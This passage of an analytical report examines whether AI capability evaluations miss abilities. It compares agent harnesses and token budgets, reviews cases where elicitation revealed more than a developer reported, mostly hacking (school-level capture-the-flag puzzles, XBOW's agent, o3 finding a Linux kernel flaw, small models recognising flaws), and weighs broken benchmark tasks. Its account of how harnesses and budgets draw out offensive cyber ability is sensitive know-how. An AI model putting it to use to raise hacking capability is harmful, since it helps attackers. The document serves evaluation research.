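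METR compared the harnesses using the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the existing results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

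The transcripts suggest that the companies' harnesses didn't do better because they are built mainly for people who check in on the work, and nobody does that in METR's tasks. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly. It also used up most of a limited number of queries on a script that didn't print the answers.

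A small token budget doesn't seem to explain the result. Claude Code's performance was still rising at the original limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. McFadyen and colleagues also found small gains when they raised already generous budgets on software tasks.

The finding has limits, some of which METR notes. It covers only two models, both from 2025. METR's versions of the two harnesses were still rough, and a few prompt changes might have improved results moderately. GPT-5-Codex, which was made for Codex, might have done better in that harness than GPT-5, although METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A smaller gain could still move a model past a capability threshold. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.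 METR therefore compared each company's harness with whichever of its own two seemed better for that company's model, and a tester with only one general harness might do worse.

Equal scores also don't mean that two harnesses reveal the same abilities. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two harnesses on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each run solved 32 tasks, so together they must have solved 38, or 97%. Liu and Han's results suggest that a second run in the same harness might have produced much of that gain.

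METR's result is still evidence that a simple harness doesn't have to hide much of a model's ability. It is easiest to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results if harnesses lower scores mainly through specific defects. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that the model relied on, whereas ReAct, as METR runs it, gives a model what it needs for METR's tasks. Replacing a harness that has no such defect with another competent one may make little difference.

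### When the gaps are large and when they are small

The gaps tend to be largest on long tasks, which use up small budgets and overflow the model's memory. They are also large when the model can check its work, because it can then tell which of its extra attempts succeeded. A missing tool can matter just as much if nothing else in the harness does the same job. Multi-stage hacking has all of these features, so a low score on a cyber range with a small budget is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

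The gaps tend to be small when both harnesses are competent, when the usual budget is already generous, when the model has no way to check its answers, or when it already solves nearly everything. On Liu and Han's larger set, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three of their harnesses, which left little room for improvement.

None of these comparisons used the labs' tests for biological weapons. On written questions about laboratory work, a larger budget might add almost nothing, as on HealthBench, or it might raise scores as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, by about 12 points. Tasks that depend on specialised design software may be more sensitive to tools, but that is a guess until somebody runs the same model with and without the tools.

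### Do the same changes help every lab's models?

Leaving out a useful technique makes several labs underestimate their models at once only if the technique would have helped all of those models. The best evidence of such a shared benefit is for larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI on UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Newer models usually gained more, so a low limit shared by all labs would lead them all to underestimate their models, and the labs with the strongest models would tend to underestimate the most.

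Preserving memory may also help models from more than one company. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its own open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%, but the two harnesses may differ in ways other than memory. OpenAI's models could still be unusually sensitive to losing their reasoning, because OpenAI trains them to keep it.

How a harness organises the work matters much less evenly. In Starace's study, moving from ReAct to the three-role agent changed scores on the harder questions as follows, again leaving out attempts affected by the connection fault:

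| Model | Company | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | +22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +19.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | +1.6 |

The changes for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero. If all three companies had relied on this ReAct loop, Anthropic would have underestimated its models badly, while the other two would hardly have underestimated theirs. The result also doesn't hold consistently within one company, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe on METR's tasks.

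Two smaller comparisons suggest that a harness may cause similar errors across models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct was the worst harness for all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But the comparison used only 15 customer-service tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that each harness tended to fail in its own way whichever model it ran. One harness, for instance, often stalled until time ran out. But for the same model, success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses.

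Changing the harness can change how models rank if it affects some models' scores more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking. The agreement score was 0.85 on a hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test, with a wide margin of error.

A budget that is too small is therefore a more likely cause of shared underestimation than a shared agent design. Some labs do share limits, such as a single attempt per task on CyberGym, but it is unknown whether these hide similar amounts of ability. McFadyen and colleagues, Starace, METR, and Liu and Han tested no models from Meta or xAI, and none of them compared the effect of fine-tuning across current models from several labs.

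## Which abilities were found only after release, and had any lab measured them?

Evidence that a lab has released a model with abilities its tests missed comes from people who got the model to do more than its developer had reported. Experiments with a fixed model show how much ability a weak test can miss, but not whether this has happened with a released model.

An ability that surprises the public after release may already have been known to the developer, so four questions apply to every case below. What had the developer measured before release? Did a better prompt, a better harness, a larger budget, or a user trying something new reveal more? Did other labs' models have the same ability without anyone measuring it? How large was the difference between what the developer measured and what was found later?

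A case is a shared miss, in the strict sense, only if at least two labs' models had the ability and none of those labs' tests revealed it before release. If the evidence covers only one lab's model, the case counts as that lab's miss. It doesn't count as a miss at all if the developer already knew of the ability or had warned of it. The warning has to be about that particular ability. OpenAI routinely notes that its hacking results are probably lower bounds, so if a general warning were enough, no hacking ability found in its models after release could count as a miss.

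### Thinking step by step

In 2022, language models did badly on school maths problems that take several steps to solve. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" greatly improved their performance. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt contained the question and the added sentence, and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second repeated the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then ended with a phrase such as "The answer is", which the model completed.

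The table shows results on two sets of maths problems. The last column is for an older method, in which the prompt contains eight worked examples that spell out each step.

| Model | Company | Test | Question alone | With the added sentence | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| PaLM 540B | Google | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
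| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| PaLM 540B | Google | MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% | – |

On GSM8K, the sentence added 30.3 points for OpenAI's model and 30.5 for Google's. If both companies had tested with the question alone, they would have underestimated their models by almost the same amount. Ordinary examples, which give answers without the steps, raised the scores only to 15.6% and 17.9%, so including them in the tests would hardly have helped.

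But the last column shows that researchers already had a better method. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had introduced worked steps earlier, and PaLM scored higher with them than with the new sentence. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, with a second model checking its answers, had also reached 55%. Kojima and colleagues had found a much simpler way to bring out an ability that was already documented, so strictly speaking, neither company missed it. Both may have missed it before Wei's team published, but this comparison doesn't test that.

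Some of the low scores also had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's model scored 12.7% when the prompt used one phrase to request the answer and 54.3% when it used another. The second score is about the same as the 54.8% that Kojima and colleagues got with step-by-step reasoning. The added sentence raised maths scores a lot, but on another set of common-sense questions it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

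### A language model that played chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of replying in a chat. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated about 1700 and lost respectably at one rated about 2000.

The discovery depended on the prompt. Slatton had previously given GPT-4 long instructions and descriptions of the board, and it had lost badly to a program that looks only one move ahead. This time he gave the new model only a list of moves, formatted like the record of a grandmaster's game, and asked it for the next one. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used the same format and found that the model solved only about half as many chess puzzles when the list reached the same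 position through implausible moves instead of those from the real game.

A larger test supports Slatton's estimate. *Debunking the Chessboard* reports on 878 games between OpenAI's models and chess programs, and estimates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750. The model produced an illegal move in 70 of its 439 ordinary games against Stockfish, or 16%. In about 50 of those 70, it wrote the notation for a win by White instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black and usually losing badly, so most of these could count as resignations. The two chat models in the test, including GPT-4, were much less reliable.

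It is harder to measure how far anyone had underestimated the model. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* first estimated a well-prompted ChatGPT's Elo rating at around 1000, and a later correction to it put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1800 to 2000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points higher should score about 99% against the weaker one. But the two ratings belong to different models, so the 800-point gap reflects both a better prompt and a model better suited to it.

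OpenAI had published no chess rating for the model, but Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, had already written that the rating was about 1800. Slatton took this as a claim about GPT-4, and believed it only after seeing the new model play. OpenAI had also selected chess games for GPT-4's training, using only those whose players were rated 1800 or higher, according to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Staff who had selected those games and quoted that rating can't have been surprised that a closely related model could play.

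Other labs' models seem to have lacked the ability to play chess well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes a comparison by the blogger Dynomight, who gave the same query to models ranging from a small Llama to GPT-3.5. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Willison (2024) adds that no other company's model had yet played chess with any skill, and suggests that OpenAI's choice of training data explains the difference.

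That comparison could have understated how well some models could play chess. GPT-4o did badly in it at first, but Dynomight later got it to play almost as well as the older model by including three examples and having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next. Similar work on other companies' models might have improved their play too, but nobody had shown that those models had the ability. Since OpenAI's staff also knew what their own models could do with chess, the case is best classed as no miss.

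### Better agents for old hacking puzzles

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag exercises. Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, used AI models to solve 95% of the tasks they attempted. Earlier published scores were 29%, 40% and 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) says this suggests that previous studies hadn't drawn out everything the models could do.

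The four percentages come from different models and different selections of tasks. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. In the benchmark creators' test, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100. EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Palisade's team later solved 81 of 85, after leaving out 15 tasks that were faulty, needed unavailable web resources or required the model to see images. If we count those 15 as failures, Palisade's score is 81 of 100, and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 percentage points to nine.

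The more useful comparison is within Palisade's own experiments, where the set of tasks stayed the same:

| Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the original harness | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o in the original harness | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o in the improved harness | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o in the improved harness, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |

Extra attempts in the original harness added 17 solved tasks. The improved harness added another 36 with half as many attempts, and using a stronger model to plan added only two. So nearly all of the improvement came from using GPT-4o more effectively.

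The changes were simple. The original harness showed the model only its last five actions and cut off the output of each command after 500 characters. Palisade's team gave it the full history, longer outputs, more turns and a better-equipped machine. They also used the ReAct loop and had the model make a plan partway through. When they removed one improvement at a time from the best version, the largest drop, from 81 solved tasks to 73, came from removing the feature that makes the model write its commands and answers in the correct format.

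The model may have seen some of the answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this because an agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different task. They asked the agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those tasks took only one or two turns and may have been easy, so the test didn't establish whether the model had seen the answers in training. Even if we count all nine as failures, the agent solved at least 72 of the 85 tasks, or 85%. Contamination could have inflated the final score, but it wouldn't explain why the same model did so much worse in the original harness.

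OpenAI probably missed this ability. Turtayev and colleagues cite its system card for GPT-4o among the publications suggesting that frontier models couldn't do cybersecurity. OpenAI's tests and InterCode-CTF contain different puzzles, so a high score on one doesn't directly contradict a low score on the other. Still, the card gave a much weaker impression of GPT-4o, which became good at school-level hacking puzzles after a few weeks of ordinary engineering.

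This evidence doesn't show that Google DeepMind underestimated Gemini 1.0, although its 29% looks like the more obvious underestimate. Palisade's team tested the better agent only with OpenAI's models, so nobody knows what Gemini 1.0 would have scored with it, though the team could have found out at little cost. Turtayev and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI's models may have done better from the start because their training data contained part of the benchmark. If so, some of the gap between the companies' scores doesn't reflect a hidden ability in Gemini.

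Project Zero, Google's group for finding software flaws, had already done something similar with CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Turtayev and colleagues report that the group raised the score on one part of it from 24% to 76% by designing a better agent. By the end of 2024, better agents had greatly raised scores on two of the best-known public hacking benchmarks. This is a reason to suspect that several labs' models had more ability than the published scores showed, but it doesn't establish what each lab's own tests had missed.

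### GPT-5 in XBOW's agent

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's reasoning version did about as well as its predecessor, o3, in two kinds of hacking test.

One test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges at school, university and professional level. OpenAI gave the models tools on a Linux machine and measured success within 12 attempts, much as it later did for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 did no better than earlier models, and o3 scored highest on the professional challenges.

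The other test had five scenarios on simulated networks, and OpenAI ran each one 30 times. GPT-5 solved none of them without hints. With a rough plan to follow, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones, slightly more often than o3 did. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 didn't meet its "High" threshold for cyber risk, but said the scores were probably lower bounds because better harnesses or elicitation could raise them substantially.

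On 15 August, XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, announced very different results. Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, to find flaws before criminals do. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) explains that XBOW's agent had been running on a mixture of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. That version passed 55% of the company's own benchmark, and the version with GPT-5 passed 79%.

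XBOW then repeated a run against live systems whose owners had invited testing. The GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many systems as the earlier version in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to produce a working attack was 17, down from 24. When it searched for one class of flaw, none of its reports were false, compared with 18% of the earlier version's. The "doubling" in the title fits the live run better than the benchmark, where the result rose from 55% to 79%, a factor of about 1.4.

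OpenAI's harness let one model run commands on one machine. XBOW's agent gave GPT-5 much more help. Its tools were designed for language models instead of people. Several agents specialised in different classes of flaw and examined each target repeatedly from different angles. A central coordinator decided which leads to follow and kept track of what the other agents had learned.

It is tempting to read the rise from 55% to 79% as the amount by which OpenAI had underestimated GPT-5. But XBOW changed the model and kept the harness, so the 24 points measure how much better GPT-5 was than the mixture it replaced. To measure the underestimate, someone would have to keep GPT-5 and change the harness:

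| Model | Plain harness, XBOW's benchmark | XBOW's agent, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini mixture | not reported | 55% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 79% |

The bottom row of the table is missing GPT-5's score in a plain harness. If that score were 75%, XBOW's agent would have revealed little that OpenAI's method couldn't have, but if it were 30%, the agent would have revealed a great deal. XBOW also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent. Its benchmark is private, and its own staff produced the results.

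The announcement does raise a fair doubt about OpenAI's tests. GPT-5 scored level with o3 on them, but de Moor and Ziegler write that o3 had brought XBOW little benefit and GPT-5 a great deal. They attribute part of the difference to GPT-5's skill at writing long, correct sequences of commands that gather information and act on it. If that skill makes little difference on a test, the two models could score the same even though GPT-5 is far more useful to a customer with a sophisticated agent. De Moor and Ziegler don't give a score for o3, so we can't tell how far apart the two models were in XBOW's agent.

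OpenAI's own results suggested that GPT-5 may have been more capable than its score showed. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better on the simulated networks. Without hints, it solved one scenario in 2 of 30 runs, while the larger model never solved it. That difference is weak evidence, but the results with hints also favored the smaller model, which became the first to solve one of the harder scenarios. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped sooner. If so, a harness that kept it going might have raised its score.

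Pattern Labs, an outside firm now called Irregular, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before release and found it better at hacking than o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It completed several challenges that o3 had failed, did better on those both could solve, and made progress on hard ones it didn't finish. Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

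OpenAI published those findings in the same system card, eight days before XBOW's announcement. It therefore already had evidence of an improvement that its own two tests had failed to show, although it didn't know how large the improvement would be in an agent like XBOW's. OpenAI didn't miss the improvement itself, but a reader who thinks a developer should also have foreseen its size could call this a miss by one lab.

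In either case, it isn't a shared miss, though XBOW's agent had also been using Claude Sonnet and Gemini, so Anthropic's and Google's tests might have understated them too. Checking this would require comparing each company's own results with the same model's performance in XBOW's agent on the same tasks, and de Moor and Ziegler report no such comparison. The models also didn't benefit equally. Early reasoning models made the agent worse, and one of them, DeepSeek's R1, spent many minutes planning an attack before sending a single request to the website. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly when XBOW turned its reasoning on, while xAI's Grok 4 was the first model to use reasoning effectively. A lab whose tests resembled XBOW's agent would have raised its estimate for some of these models and lowered it for others.

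### A flaw in the Linux kernel

In May 2025, Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) that o3, which had done little for XBOW, had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. He had been auditing ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and used only OpenAI's standard programming interface, with no agent, harness or tools.

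Willison quotes Heelan's explanation that finding the flaw required reasoning about several connections at once and what they share. Heelan believed it was the first public account of a language model discovering a flaw of that nature. His claim does not rule out private discoveries by a lab or an attacker.

OpenAI's published hacking tests used flaws that somebody had planted or already knew about, whereas o3 found an unknown one in Heelan's audit. When OpenAI later repeated the tests for the GPT-5 system card, o3 did well on capture-the-flag challenges and about as poorly as GPT-5 on simulated networks. A model could be good at spotting unknown flaws in real code and still fail to carry an attack through a network, so o3's low score on the networks wasn't necessarily wrong.

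A new user with the right expertise revealed the ability. Heelan knew which code to examine and could tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake, tasks that a more elaborate harness would otherwise have to handle. His success is therefore a lower bound on what o3 can do with an expert. It doesn't show what o3 would do for a novice, or how often it would succeed on other code.

There is no earlier score to compare with the discovery, so the difference can't be measured. OpenAI missed the ability in the sense that its published tests didn't cover it. The case provides little evidence about the other labs. In the same post, Heelan compared o3 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 3.5 by running each model 100 times on another flaw in ksmbd. That comparison can't show what Anthropic had measured before releasing the Claude models, or whether they would have found the new flaw too. A tester could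 check whether they can find it by giving all the models the code that contains the flaw and counting both the correct reports and the false alarms.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced several serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software, and limited access to the model. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, then gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone can download. Fort concludes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of the same analysis, and that the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

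*Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes AISLE's summary that all eight models tested detected the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. One of the eight used 3.6 billion parameters at a time, far fewer than a frontier model, and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

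The small models had an easier job than Mythos. Fort isolated the code that contained each flaw, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay examining the sceptics' arguments, points out that the models were also told what kind of flaw to look for and given hints about it. Mythos had to find the flaws among large amounts of code that mostly worked correctly. The small models' results therefore don't establish that several developers' models could do what Mythos did. If they could, and none of the developers' tests had shown it, that would be a serious shared miss.

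False alarms matter more than detections in a search of that size. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* notes that the models flagged all 18 flawed samples but also 12 of 18 samples without the flaw. A model that flagged every sample would also have detected all 18 flaws, so the detections alone prove very little. If one in 1,000 pieces of code contained a real flaw, a model with the small models' rates would flag that piece and about 666 of the 999 sound ones, and an expert would have to read about 667 reports for each real flaw.

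AISLE has partly answered this objection. Its follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a complete scanner and tests it with six models on both flawed and repaired code, because a good scanner must not report flaws that have been fixed. It found that some families of small open models did surprisingly well. Fort also replied in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. He called the work with tiny models "toy experiments" and distinguished it from AISLE's record of finding new flaws in well-defended software, which he claims matches and sometimes surpasses that of Mythos.

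That record is better evidence about AISLE's whole system than about any small model, since the system chooses what to examine and checks the results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers Fort's report and another on publicly available models. Neither report settles whether Mythos is still better at turning a flaw into a usable attack. Anthropic was worried about that ability too, so even a fair test of finding flaws would cover only part of its concern.

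Small models can recognise certain serious flaws when someone shows them the right code and tells them what to look for. Several developers' models may well have had that ability without a published test to show it, especially as a number of companies that release open models report almost no dangerous-capability tests. The isolated samples don't show that the small models could also find such flaws unaided in a large body of software. The case is therefore only a possible shared miss. To establish one, a tester would need to run several companies' models on whole programs with the same budget, count the false alarms, and compare the results with what each company had measured before release.

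### How the six cases compare

None of the six cases meets the strict definition of a shared miss. Two are probably misses by a single lab, and three are not misses because the developer knew about the ability or had specific evidence of it. The case of the small models is unresolved.

The count of zero is weaker evidence against shared misses than it looks. Palisade's team used only OpenAI models, so their work couldn't have revealed a shared miss. Heelan compared o3 with two Claude models, but on a different flaw from the one he announced. XBOW used models from several companies but didn't compare harnesses. Only the step-by-step experiment tested the same improvement on two companies' models with everything else fixed, and the gains were almost equal.

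Public records also can't show what the labs measured privately. OpenAI may have known before release that GPT-4o could solve most school-level hacking puzzles, or that o3 could find new flaws in real code, and chosen not to publish it. In that case, OpenAI wouldn't have missed either ability. Other labs may have found the same abilities in their own models and not published the results, or never tested for them. The chess rating became public before the model's release only because one employee mentioned it online.

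| Case | Measured before release | What revealed more | Other labs' models | Size of difference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2022 | Higher scores with worked steps already on record | Prompt | Yes, OpenAI's and Google's | About 30 points on GSM8K for both | No miss: researchers already knew |
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 2023 | No published rating; employee gave about 1800 for GPT-4 | Prompt, and a model that continues text | No sign of it by late 2024 | From failure in chat to about 1750–1800, but across different models | No miss: OpenAI's staff knew |
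| School-level hacking, GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's own tests, which gave a weaker impression | Harness, prompt and more attempts | Not tested | From 26 to 79 of 85 tasks | One lab's miss, probably |
| Linux kernel flaw, o3, 2025 | Puzzles and simulated networks | Expert user | Not shown for this flaw | No earlier score | One lab's miss, on the public record |
| Hacking in XBOW's agent, GPT-5, 2025 | Level with o3 in OpenAI's tests, better in Pattern Labs' | Specialised harness | Used in the agent, but no comparison of harnesses | Unknown; the 24 points compare models | No miss in direction: OpenAI had published the outside finding |
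| Mythos flaws, small open models, 2026 | Few published tests from several open-model developers | New users, isolated code and hints | Several models recognised the flaws | Unknown for whole programs | Possible shared miss, not established |

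## Do faults in shared tests lower scores or raise them?

A mistake in a shared test, such as a wrong answer in the key, affects every lab that uses the test, however good the lab's harness or large its budget. Faulty tests are therefore a plausible cause of shared misses, though none of the six cases above is a proven example. But faulty tasks can accept bad work as well as reject good work, so whether faults raise or lower a score depends on how common each kind is and how many points it adds or removes.

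### Coding tasks that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use real changes to open-source software. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers made the change. Hidden tests then check whether the model's version works. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests can require details that another correct solution lacks.

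OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had already screened for faults. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

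The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10%. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may reflect a shortage of passable tasks rather than a limit to the models' skill.

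OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that test too and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was roughly 30%. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

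In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking suspect tasks. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and sorted them by their main fault, which makes it possible to count the faults in each direction:

| Main fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
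|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or test machine at fault | lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give the solution away | raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests too weak to catch incomplete work | raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | unclear | 15 | 6 |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. Grading faults inflate the 403, because many of the repairs to them only narrowed the set of tests that ran, and the old versions may have graded most solutions correctly. Without the row for grading faults, the count is 156 to 56.

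The repairs also provided direct evidence that a fault can hide an ability in several labs' models at once. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system the team had tried on the old version, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had failed the same 18. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Clearer instructions may have made the tasks a little easier, but in the example Dan and colleagues describe, the old instructions just omitted the requirement to drop ".app" from the end of a program's name. Fifteen tasks are about 2% of the original set, so this shared underestimate is small, though well documented.

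### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

If 30% of tasks are broken, 70% looks like the highest possible score. Yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The two figures are compatible because a broken task isn't always an impossible one. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks, *p* the share of sound tasks that a model passes, and *q* the share of broken tasks that it passes. Then

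score = (1 − b) × p + b × q

If 30% of the tasks are broken (*b* = 30%), a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 34% of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. That minimum is 28% with the AI agents' lower count of broken tasks and 42% with the engineers' higher count.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, because they let incomplete solutions through. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Subtracting those from their 34.1% leaves about a quarter of the tasks that might reject correct work, which raises the ceiling only to about 75%. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks whose requirements were too strict, missing or misleading. It could have guessed what the original programmers would do, remembered their solution from training, or found it online.

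Alternatively, fewer tasks may be unfair than OpenAI thinks. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who independently checked the whole set estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. If the figure is 15%, the ceiling would be 85%, and a score of 80.3% would need no explanation.

### Wrong answers in a mathematics key

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350.

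A wrong answer key nearly always lowers scores. A model that solves the problem gets no credit, and a model that makes a mistake benefits only if its wrong answer matches the key. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions two faulty problems that had denied credit to several versions of GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5 Pro. When Epoch AI corrected the whole set, rankings stayed similar but scores rose "across the board", according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

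We would expect that pattern from a fault that affects every model. A broken problem lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have solved it, so labs with the best models lose the most points. Suppose 40 of 100 equally hard problems have wrong answer keys. A model able to solve 90% of the 100 scores 54, while a model able to solve 30% scores 18. The stronger model is still ahead, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the fault, but the test has understated the stronger model's ability by 36 points and the weaker model's by only 12.

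Before FrontierMath was corrected, the best models may have been scoring close to the highest score its faults allowed. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% if every fault blocked credit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on those tiers before the correction. Some faults were probably mild enough for models to get credit anyway, which would make the real maximum higher than 57%.

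OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of its problems, which could have raised its own models' scores. Epoch AI checks for this by withholding some problems from OpenAI. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the withheld ones, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

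### When the hard tasks run out

A sound test can also hide ability if it is too easy. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, so the test can't measure how much better a stronger model is. Dan and colleagues warn that small score differences between the top systems no longer reflect differences in ability.

METR's time horizons have a similar limit, because its suite has so few very long tasks. But the error can go either way, unlike the error in a simple percentage. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a length where METR has little or no data.

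Suppose a model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks. If its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, it reaches 50% at 32 hours. If the rate falls by 15 points, it reaches 50% at 16 hours. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, the result of one task can move the measured success rate in that range by 20 points, so METR can hardly tell those two rates of decline apart.

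Refusals lower scores too, mainly on dangerous subjects, as they did in GPT-6 Astra's biology test. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to report how many test samples refusals affected, which lets readers work out how high the score might have been. Refusals rarely affect ordinary coding or mathematics tests, so audits of those tests may understate how much faults lower scores in biology and hacking.

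### Answers from memory and from the web

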